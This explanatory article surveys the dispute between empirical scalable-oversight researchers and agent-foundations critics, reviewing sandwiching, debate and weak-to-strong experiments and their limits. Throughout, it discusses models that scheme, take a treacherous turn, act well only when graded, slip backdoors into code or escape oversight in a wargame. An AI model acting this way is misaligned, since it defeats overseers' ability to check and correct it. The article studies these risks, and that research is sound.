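# Does empirical oversight research skip the hard part of alignment? The agent-foundations critique and the replies

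## What is the dispute about, and who is in it?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of current practice relies on judging a model's answers. Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text. Then people, or other models in their place, compare its answers and mark the better ones, and further training makes similar answers more likely. This works as long as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one, which becomes doubtful once the model knows more than they do. Someone with no medical training can say which of two pieces of health advice reads better, but may easily be wrong about which one would help the patient.

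The *overseer* is the person, model, or combination of people and models whose judgments are used to train or restrain an AI system. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for keeping supervision reliable when the system knows or can do more than its overseer. To test such a method, an experimenter needs *ground truth*, meaning correct answers that come from a source other than the overseer being tested. Present-day experiments have ground truth, but a developer supervising a system more capable than any human might not have it for questions nobody has settled.

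Since 2021, some researchers have studied this problem through experiments with existing models and deliberately handicapped overseers. Critics, most of them at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, object that the experiments leave out what makes alignment hard. They think the stakes are very high. In *The Problem*, a 2025 statement, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

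### Outer and inner alignment

Training can go wrong in two ways. Outer alignment is the problem of rewarding the right thing. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the model to adopt that thing as its goal, even though training acts only on its behaviour.

Food provides examples of both outer and inner failures. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes elaborate milkshakes and burgers that restaurants design for photographs, which are awkward to eat and taste mediocre. A dish that looks good usually is good, until cooks start working very hard on looks. This is an outer failure because the restaurants met their standard, but the standard was wrong. MIRI uses evolution to illustrate inner failure. Natural selection selected for exactly one thing, reproductive success, but the humans it shaped developed a taste for sugar and fat instead.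 That taste matched good nutrition until people invented junk food.

A flawless overseer would therefore solve only the outer problem. MIRI considers the inner problem more fundamental, arguing that developers cannot yet reliably give a system any goal they choose, good or bad.

The inner failure that matters most for oversight is *scheming*, in which a model behaves well under observation to pursue other goals later. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) uses an older, closely related term, "treacherous turn", for a system that acts as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment. To scheme, a model must have a wrong goal, recognize that someone is watching, and expect a better opportunity afterwards. An overseer who grades only outputs could not tell a competent schemer from an honest model.

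### Robust delegation

Theorists had posed the oversight problem before anyone ran these experiments. *Agent foundations* is theoretical research on the nature of goals, agency, and trust between agents, and its practitioners want results that apply to AI of any capability. Demski and Garrabrant set out its open questions in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot model everything, and it is made of parts, so it can change. If it is too limited to reach its goals, it can build a tool or a successor, or it can learn. In each case, something more capable then acts in its place. Robust delegation is the problem of getting the more capable agent to keep serving the original agent's goals.

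A human building an AI faces this problem, and so does an AI that rewrites itself. Demski and Garrabrant also give an example without any AI, which is royal succession. A ruler who cannot write down exactly what he wants for the kingdom can hardly guarantee that his heir will provide it, and an heir who only did what the ruler foresaw would be of little use. The heir must also act in situations the ruler could not have understood, on behalf of a ruler whose wishes he can see are inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant think malice is only part of the worry about a successor, because "we don't even know what it means not to be" malicious.

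They also ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything in particular, and an adult who frames the questions cleverly can make it seem to want almost anything. The helper has to be in some sense bigger than the agent it helps to be more capable, so that agent cannot supervise it very well.

One proposal in decision theory shows how bad the mismatch can get. It has an agent choose in advance, from a state of ignorance, how it will react to every possible observation. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations, the earlier, smaller agent has to choose among 10¹⁰ complete rules for reacting, while the later agent chooses among only ten actions.

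Demski and Garrabrant use the term *Vingean reflection* for the requirement that an agent be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the same goals, without being able to predict what that self will do. A traveller does this when she plans the route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to her future self. Formal models of this trust face two problems. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves ends up inconsistent. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, by which a sufficiently rich formal system that proves all its own proofs are sound can prove anything, including falsehoods. An agent that trusts its successor without any such reason can stay consistent but put a task off forever, confident each day that it will do the job later. In 2018 the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such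 as those that aim for a good-enough threshold.

The same work contains an early form of the complaint about easy cases. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once somebody optimizes it, and Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. First, the measure may only partly predict the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get less skill than expected. Second, the two may be correlated without the measure causing the goal, so changing the measure may not change the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. Third, a very strong search can reach cases outside the range where the measure and the goal agreed. Fourth, an intelligent agent can manipulate the measure, and it has reason to wait until testing is over. They expect these failures to appear roughly in that order as optimization gets stronger, so a researcher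 who has dealt with the mild ones on weak systems has no assurance about manipulation.

Some of this theory yields guarantees. A *quantilizer* is an agent that optimizes only moderately. Suppose a proxy score overrates actions from some trusted distribution by at most *c* on average. The quantilizer ranks those actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *f*, and picks among them at random. In the worst case, all the error is in the fraction it keeps, so the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. With *c* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, the bound is 0.1. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build a successor that is also a quantilizer, so the guarantee may not hold for the successor.

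### From theory to experiment

Machine-learning researchers study a particular model instead of an arbitrary successor. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had absorbed enough medicine to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum, but mostly imitated them. She proposed that researchers practise on such gaps by choosing a task with no simple scoring rule, having people less knowledgeable than the model train it, and seeing whether they can draw out its full ability. The best-known designs are sandwiching, in which experts check what the non-experts achieved, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. Both produce measurements on the kind of network that companies deploy, and researchers can discard ideas that fail and try others. But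 Demski and Garrabrant wanted an account of trust that holds for a successor of any ability, whereas an oversight experiment measures how well one procedure did, on chosen tasks, with a model whose answers somebody could still check. The two sides disagree about how much anyone can infer from such a measurement about far more capable systems.

### The parties

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team (Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, 2023), developed many of the ideas behind scalable oversight. His *iterated amplification* starts with an overseer of modest ability and strengthens it with many simulated copies, which split a hard question into pieces that each copy can handle. Demski and Garrabrant discussed the idea in 2018 and thought it required a lot of the initial overseer, which must know how to split up problems without starting harmful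 computations.

Cotra argued that practice on present models would reveal serious problems while the models are still too weak to do catastrophic harm. Samuel Bowman at Anthropic led early experiments on sandwiching, and Collin Burns at OpenAI led early experiments on weak-to-strong generalization. Jan Leike argued for going further and using oversight to get a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability, which could then do much of the remaining alignment work. In 2023 OpenAI backed him with a "Superalignment" team, which he led with the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured and set a four-year goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, was delighted by the commitment but could not see how the plan made the hard parts any easier. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely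 defer to AIs?* later took the idea further and considers having AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors. Such a plan would be another case of robust delegation.

Among the critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. His main complaint was that nobody knew where GPT-3's medical knowledge was located or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for work on understanding the model's internals than for better ways of influencing it from outside. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reviewed the field's research plans in 2022 and concluded that most of them assume away the central difficulty. He wrote the survey as dialogues with imaginary versions of his colleagues, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them. He credited Wentworth as one of the few working on the actual problem, but doubted that his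 approach would work. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that the main bottleneck is the ignorance of the humans who would be outsourcing the research.

The camps overlap. Yudkowsky accepted Cotra's description of him as cautiously optimistic about her proposal, at least compared with other alignment work outside MIRI. Soares endorses interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but doubts that it will be enough. By 2023 Christiano, the leading theorist of oversight, had turned to abstract mathematical work. Aschenbrenner complained that it was too abstract, arguing that progress in deep learning has come almost entirely from experiment.

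Evan Hubinger is the hardest to assign to a side. While at MIRI in 2021, he commented on Cotra's draft that he worried work on useful applications would turn into product engineering, and her replies partly persuaded him. Soares's survey nevertheless lists one of Hubinger's plans among those that make no progress on the hard problem. Hubinger later went to Anthropic, where in late 2025 he called current models quite well aligned but expected the problem to become substantially harder. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is also somewhere in the middle. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he takes some comfort that the difficulty of evaluating AI work also slows research on making AI more capable, which gives companies a strong reason to work on it. He adds that the solution may come too late for alignment.

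### The objections, and a short chronology

The critics make three objections:

1. An AI's capabilities may generalize to new domains while its alignment does not, an event that Soares named the *sharp left turn* in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).
2. A capable model may optimize against its overseer, winning approval it does not deserve, without anyone noticing.
3. People who hand alignment research to AI may be unable to tell sound work from work that only looks sound.

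The exchange has run roughly as follows.

- 2021: Cotra proposes sandwiching; Yudkowsky and Hubinger comment from MIRI.
- 2022: Soares publishes the sharp left turn argument and his survey of research plans. Bowman and colleagues report a first sandwiching experiment.
- 2023: Wentworth publishes his case against outsourcing in March, OpenAI announces the Superalignment team in July, and Burns and colleagues release their weak-to-strong results in December.
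- 2024: Leike leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, and OpenAI dissolves the team.
- 2025: MIRI issues *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares follow it with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- 2026: Researchers report trials in which AI agents carry out alignment research themselves.

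## What have oversight experiments measured so far?

Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a model whose ability at some task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts train or question the model without any help from the experts, including their writings, and the experts judge the result at the end. Cotra suggested, for instance, that people who cannot program try to bring a coding model up to the standard that software engineers had already reached with it. The non-experts could train other models to explain technical terms to them, split a problem among many people, or get the model to justify its answers in language they understood.

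The expert group makes success measurable. Non-experts working alone could judge success only by their own satisfaction, and an answer that merely sounds right would satisfy them too. With experts available, an experimenter can compare the model's behavior under each group's supervision. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the gap between the two as the measure of an oversight method, and applies the design to people who want software but can neither specify it fully nor check the model's plan for it.

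In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it does the task well, and experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The aim is a method that works in the inner loop at the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop on a system that outperforms every expert. Bowman and colleagues use a narrow definition of misalignment, under which a model is misaligned on a task if it does badly when simply asked but would do well after a little extra training or a few worked examples. A model can be misaligned in this sense without having any goal of its own.

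### People with an unreliable assistant

For their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that come largely from practice exams and often need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they depended on the model to find things in the text. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and it made frequent mistakes. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

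| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either did alone. On the exam questions, they closed a little over half the gap between their unaided score and the estimated expert score. They learned to trust the model on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, which let them catch contradictions in the model's answers. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

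The table leaves out one participant per task. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, so Bowman and colleagues did not consider them non-experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which removed one of the main difficulties of oversight. Even so, when their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues took the experiment as evidence that researchers could study oversight with existing models. They did not claim that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable ones.

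Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. That would make sense if people mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. In an invented example with numbers close to those in the table, someone knows 40 answers in 100 and guesses among four options on the others. Alone, she scores about 55. If the model is right on 60% of the questions she doesn't know, they score 76 together without her detecting any errors. Questions that people find hard are probably harder for the model too, so this strategy may not explain the whole gain. The advantage shrinks as models improve, because the overseer knows fewer things that the model does not.

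Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would not help much. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The participants knew that the model was usually right but not always. When asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by accepting all its answers.

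There were some signs of real oversight. The half of participants who first read the model's arguments for both options were no more accurate overall, but in an exploratory analysis they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones where an overseer matters. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These successes were too few to make up for the correct answers that participants rejected.

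If people's questioning methods worked well, a developer might train a model to copy them and so produce better feedback for later models. Recchia and colleagues tested a simple version of this by showing GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, one participant's conversation and telling it to use the same strategy on new questions. They had set a target of raising its accuracy by ten points from 75%. None of the conversations achieved this, though one raised it to 84.9%. In a second study, participants checked a model's long answers by searching online, and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

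*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied human raters on a Google DeepMind task, checking facts in AI outputs. Combining AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. An AI assistant also made the human raters more accurate. But they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

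### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, the researchers assign that answer, and it is right half the time.

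In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. They balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate did better when the researchers pooled several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Confident individuals were also more often right. Three quarters of judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, but these made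 up only 28% of the total.

Training a model through debate would require far more judgments than people could supply, so a company would probably use AI judges. Reading debates had mixed effects on these judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion among AI judges did not reliably help either. In panels of copies of a single model, judges tended to adopt the majority view whether or not it was right. Mixed panels of seven judges improved by about six points after discussion.

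*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also tested human judges, using claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that it can be artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. A fairer comparison lets the consultant argue for the answer it prefers, and Recchia and colleagues observe that oversight methods have struggled to beat this version reliably. Debate's results also depend on what information the debaters have. In the earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate worked better than consultancy when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

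### Training a strong model on weak labels

Sandwiching and debate are meant to improve the overseer's judgments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether a strong model trained on flawed judgments could still do better than its supervisor. The researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor, which made experiments quick to run and let them vary the gap in ability between the supervisor and the strong model.

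This might not work, because a model trained to match its supervisor's labels could learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped for better results because a large model has already learned a great deal by predicting text. If it can write complicated code, it probably also represents whether the code does what the user wanted. Training on the labels then only has to get the model to use a concept it has already learned.

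The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers (that is, train it further on a particular task). This is the weak supervisor. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the supervision is good.

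The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75. The student has recovered three quarters of the accuracy it could have lost to flawed labels. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the flaws did not reduce its accuracy. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same procedure and formula.

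Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They began with plain fine-tuning, which only trains the student to match the weak labels. On 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On best-move chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size.

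The third family of tasks was *reward modelling*. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers use its predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest to how companies align their products. The results were poor, with PGR usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that training superhuman models on human feedback would probably work badly without new techniques.

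They then tried several improvements, and the most successful was an *auxiliary confidence loss*. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which ordinarily grows when the student departs from a label. The extra term strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label, so a student that strongly favours another answer can keep it. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could thus bring GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. But for smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

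Chess and reward modelling needed other methods. On chess, Burns and colleagues got better results by having the supervisor train a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, using no data on which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

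The student did copy some of its supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 0.05 to PGR in reward modelling and about 0.15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. Larger students, however, copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

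Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against ground truth during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks for later tests. They also acknowledged that their set-up differs from supervising superhuman models in ways that may make their results look better than they should.

### What PGR leaves out

PGR depends on how many answers are correct, not on which errors remain. In the worked example, the supervisor gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the student gets 250 wrong. Those 250 errors might be scattered over the hardest questions, and a second check could then catch many of them. Or they might all come from one misconception that the student learned from its supervisor, and the supervisor would then approve all of them. PGR is 0.75 in both cases, but the second student could be much more dangerous if the misconception is about,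 say, which code is safe to run.

PGR also doesn't measure whether the model would behave the same way unobserved. It is a score on test questions, so a student that gives its best answers only when it expects to be graded would score the same as one that always does. Researchers have since experimented with students that mislead weak teachers on purpose. AI agents working on weak-to-strong training have reached a PGR of 0.97, but even a score that high would leave both questions open.

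PGR also doesn't show the size of the gap. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), one experiment trains students to classify text and tests them on data that differs from the training data. The supervisor, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 68.2%, and an eight-billion-parameter student had a ceiling of 72.2%. The best method, which combines three weak supervisors, reached a PGR of 0.75. That matches the PGR in the worked example, but it represents three extra correct answers per hundred instead of fifteen.

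In the same experiment, the confidence loss did worse than plain fine-tuning. Its PGR was 0.005 with the Llama models, against 0.11 for plain fine-tuning, and 0.18 with a pair of Qwen models, against 0.30. Another method had a PGR below zero on both pairs, so the student ended up worse than its supervisor. These models are far smaller than GPT-4, and the gaps between them are narrow. Burns and colleagues had already found the confidence loss less useful when the gap was small. Still, the 2023 results would have been a poor basis for choosing a method for these models.

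### Wider gaps and missing answers

Most measurements so far come from modest gaps between supervisor and student, but the hard case for oversight is a large gap. When Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and enlarged the student, PGR rose on the language benchmarks and fell on chess. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger alignment gains when the two models are close in size. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But larger students also made better use of weak supervision, so the effect of widening the gap in these experiments depended on whether the student became stronger or the supervisor became weaker.

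Theoretical results suggest that the supervisor is one of the main limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors in classification tasks. These bounds imply that the supervisor must itself generalize well and be well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Training must also stop before the student fits the supervisor's mistakes. For tasks that predict a quantity, the paper shows that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree, so disagreement may be a sign of improvement in those cases.

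All of these experiments need correct answers to produce a score, and for some tasks no single expert can supply them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) partly addresses this by using labels that rule out an answer without identifying the right one. A specialist can often give such a label even when she can't answer the full question. For example, each question might have four options, with experts ruling out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time, it picks a wrong option about 30% of the time, so its accuracy is about 70%. The experimenter can estimate this without knowing the right answer to any particular question, but the specialists must still be right about what they rule out.

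Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate directly how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

- In Mafia, a party game, villagers have to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In debate, a judge has to pick the correct side.
- In a coding game, the overseer has to spot a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that the opponent has slipped into a program.
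- In a wargame, the overseer has to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by their Elo scores on a public site where people vote on models' answers. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger model should win about ten contests in eleven. They then fitted curves relating this general score to skill at each game, and used the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed.

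At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the wargame. These figures already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, but a judge who flips a coin is right half of the time. Success rates fell further as the overseen system grew stronger.

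The debate game did show one hopeful trend, in that more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. Engels and colleagues thought oversight methods should aim for this pattern, in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. The estimates are rough. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer, and playing an escaping AI is much easier than escaping. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially over time, but could not because many of the models were proprietary.

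## Why do critics call these experiments easy cases?

When an oversight method works in an experiment, the result carries over to more capable systems only if the reason it worked still applies to them. Suppose people without medical training get health advice from a model by looking up each claim in a reference book, and doctors confirm that the advice is good. Their method would not help with claims that no book contains. Burns and colleagues accept this standard, and call a set-up analogous if its results do not rely on assumptions that will break down later. In earlier experiments, people had mostly supervised models weaker than themselves. Burns and colleagues think their own set-up removed this large difference from the eventual problem, but they do not claim to have removed the others.

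At least six differences remain. The one about the supervisor's mistakes is specific to weak-to-strong training, and the others also affect sandwiching.

| | In the experiments | With a system more capable than any human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The experimenters have them, or know experts who do | Perhaps nobody has them |
| Failure | Does no harm, and the researchers try again | May be impossible to undo |
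| Checking | The model does not plan around its checkers | The model might |
| Tasks | Narrow, with short answers | Long and open-ended |
| The supervisor's mistakes | Come from a small model, and a large one copies them poorly | Come from humans, whom the model may predict very well |
| Where the skill comes from | Text in which people already do the task | Partly from training that no human demonstrated |

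Burns and colleagues list only the last two, which they call *imitation saliency* and *pretraining leakage*, as the main disanalogies. But they also concede the other four in some form. They write that nobody will have ground truth for tasks humans cannot evaluate, and that a single failure with a superintelligent system could be catastrophic. Their plan assumes that a newly pretrained model has no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. They also turned all 22 language benchmarks into questions with two possible answers, and name complicated writing tasks as work still to do. The two sides mostly agree on what the differences are, but disagree about how much they matter and whether better experiments would remove them.

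### Practising while failure is survivable

Cotra favored experimenting anyway because engineers usually make progress by building and improving prototypes, and she wanted alignment researchers to do the same. She expected some of the benefits to be mundane, such as learning whom to hire as judges, how to train them, how to word the questions, and how to combine their answers.

She also had to explain how this work would help against a treacherous turn. She admitted she was very uncertain, and called it a weakness that her suggested projects were not designed to elicit such behaviour. She guessed that small-scale treachery would appear before the full-blown kind, so people experienced with these models could look for it where it was most likely. She added that hardly any other research addressed the problem directly, and that a good part of the total risk came from more ordinary failures.

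This argument depends on early failures resembling later ones. If a weak model deceives its overseers clumsily, researchers can study the deception and fix it. But the same fix might not work on skilled deception, and the experiment would look like a success whether or not it did.

Retrying also makes it more likely that a faulty method will pass the expert check by luck. Suppose each faulty method has a 5% chance of passing this way. If researchers try 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Holding back some tasks for a final test reduces this problem, but only if nobody revises the method after seeing the result.

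### The comments of 2021

Yudkowsky and Hubinger commented on Cotra's draft at the start of March 2021, and Yudkowsky's comments were much milder than MIRI's later writing would suggest. He fully agreed with her passages on prototypes and on meeting problems early. He thought humanity was very far from succeeding, but did not see that as a reason to withhold resources from anything hopeful. The draft had said that most MIRI researchers probably found this kind of work very unpromising or even harmful. He called this unfair and endorsed Cotra's replacement, which described his view as "cautious relative optimism". He wrote that if Open Philanthropy did not fund a good proposal of this kind, he would email other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it.

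His main reservation was that he would have preferred researchers to study GPT-3's internals rather than work on it from outside as a black box. He also advised Cotra to describe the problem precisely and leave the solution open, since about 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well.

Cotra wrote that Go presents no real alignment problem, because the rules determine who won and this signal can keep improving a player indefinitely. Yudkowsky replied that an incorruptible signal solves only part of the problem. Training that searches hard enough for a good Go player might produce a system that has goals of its own and plays well for its own reasons. Cotra changed the sentence to say that Go has no *outer* alignment problem. If Yudkowsky is right, even an experiment with perfect answer keys can miss the failure that worries MIRI most.

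Sandwiching seemed to him a different project from getting GPT-3 to reveal what it knows, and in some ways more ambitious, because the system has to do better than the judgments that train it. He thought much of this was a capability problem, but he saw a related alignment problem that was more important. Some inputs fool people, and a system that searches for inputs people approve of may find exactly those. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easily fooled, and have people who are harder to fool check the result.

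He attached three conditions to this test: the system must be too weak to fool the second group, it must not anticipate that a second group will check its answers, and the researchers must not try too many times. All three can hold in a laboratory today. But a system that understands how people evaluate AI could break the second condition by guessing that the checkers exist, even if nobody tells it about them.

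### How far does a success carry?

Cotra thought that methods proven by sandwiching had a good chance of continuing to work on stronger models. If the same tools helped people at several levels of ability, in several fields, without borrowing anything from the experts, she saw no particular reason why they would stop working when a model went from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

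Yudkowsky answered that anyone reasoning this way must hedge very carefully. He asked whether the model in the experiment had been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, whether the researchers had applied only a little optimization, and whether the test conditions matched the training conditions. He argued that a very capable AI would change the world it acts in, creating conditions it wasn't trained for. He wanted researchers who claim success to list the experimental conditions their method might depend on, but he did not call the experiments useless.

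The two positions are partly compatible. Cotra's inference covers a small step past human ability, along a path where the method has already worked several times. Yudkowsky's conditions concern changes in kind, which would come after all of those successes.

Of his conditions, the match between training and test is the easiest to study with present models. When the two differ, plain weak-to-strong training can leave the student worse than its supervisor. The best method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* combines several supervisors and beats the alternatives by more than 30%. Researchers can therefore use experiments to expose and reduce this weakness, but they chose these shifts in advance, and no model was changing its surroundings.

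By 2023 the criticism had become harsher. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's plan as work on relatively easy problems in the hope that this will make the hard ones approachable. He allows that this makes sense if the easy problems are holding up the hard ones. When Yudkowsky asked Leike how his team would know it was failing, Leike answered that they would measure progress on each part of the research plan, watch how quickly AI developed, and see how well GPT-5, OpenAI's next large model, was aligned. Mowshowitz considers that last measure fatal, because better alignment of GPT-5 might be no evidence of whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

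He also pointed out that a method that would work on a very capable system might fail on GPT-5 because GPT-5 is not capable enough to carry it out. His example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles. He expected it to work only while a model is capable enough to follow the procedure but not capable enough to get around it. If he is right that some methods work only within a limited range of capability, a failed experiment, like a successful one, is weak evidence about how a method would work on stronger systems.

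This kind of complaint also comes from outside MIRI. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* discusses misaligned personas, the main inner alignment problem seen in practice so far, and calls what researchers have encountered "the easy version".

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

EleutherAI's *weak to strong* explains that a student could in principle fit the training data better by learning its supervisor's mistakes as well as the task. With unlimited data, plain training should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero.

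Present experiments may understate this danger. GPT-4 learned to predict human-written text and had little practice at predicting a small model's mistakes on a question-answering task. A superhuman model would probably be excellent at predicting people. If people trained it, it might give the answers they would give instead of the better ones it could give, and they would be unlikely to notice because its answers would look right to them.

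Burns and colleagues tested how much their results depended on this. In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to every question stating what the weak supervisor thought, so that the student could imitate it just by copying. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though this method still helped on several tasks.

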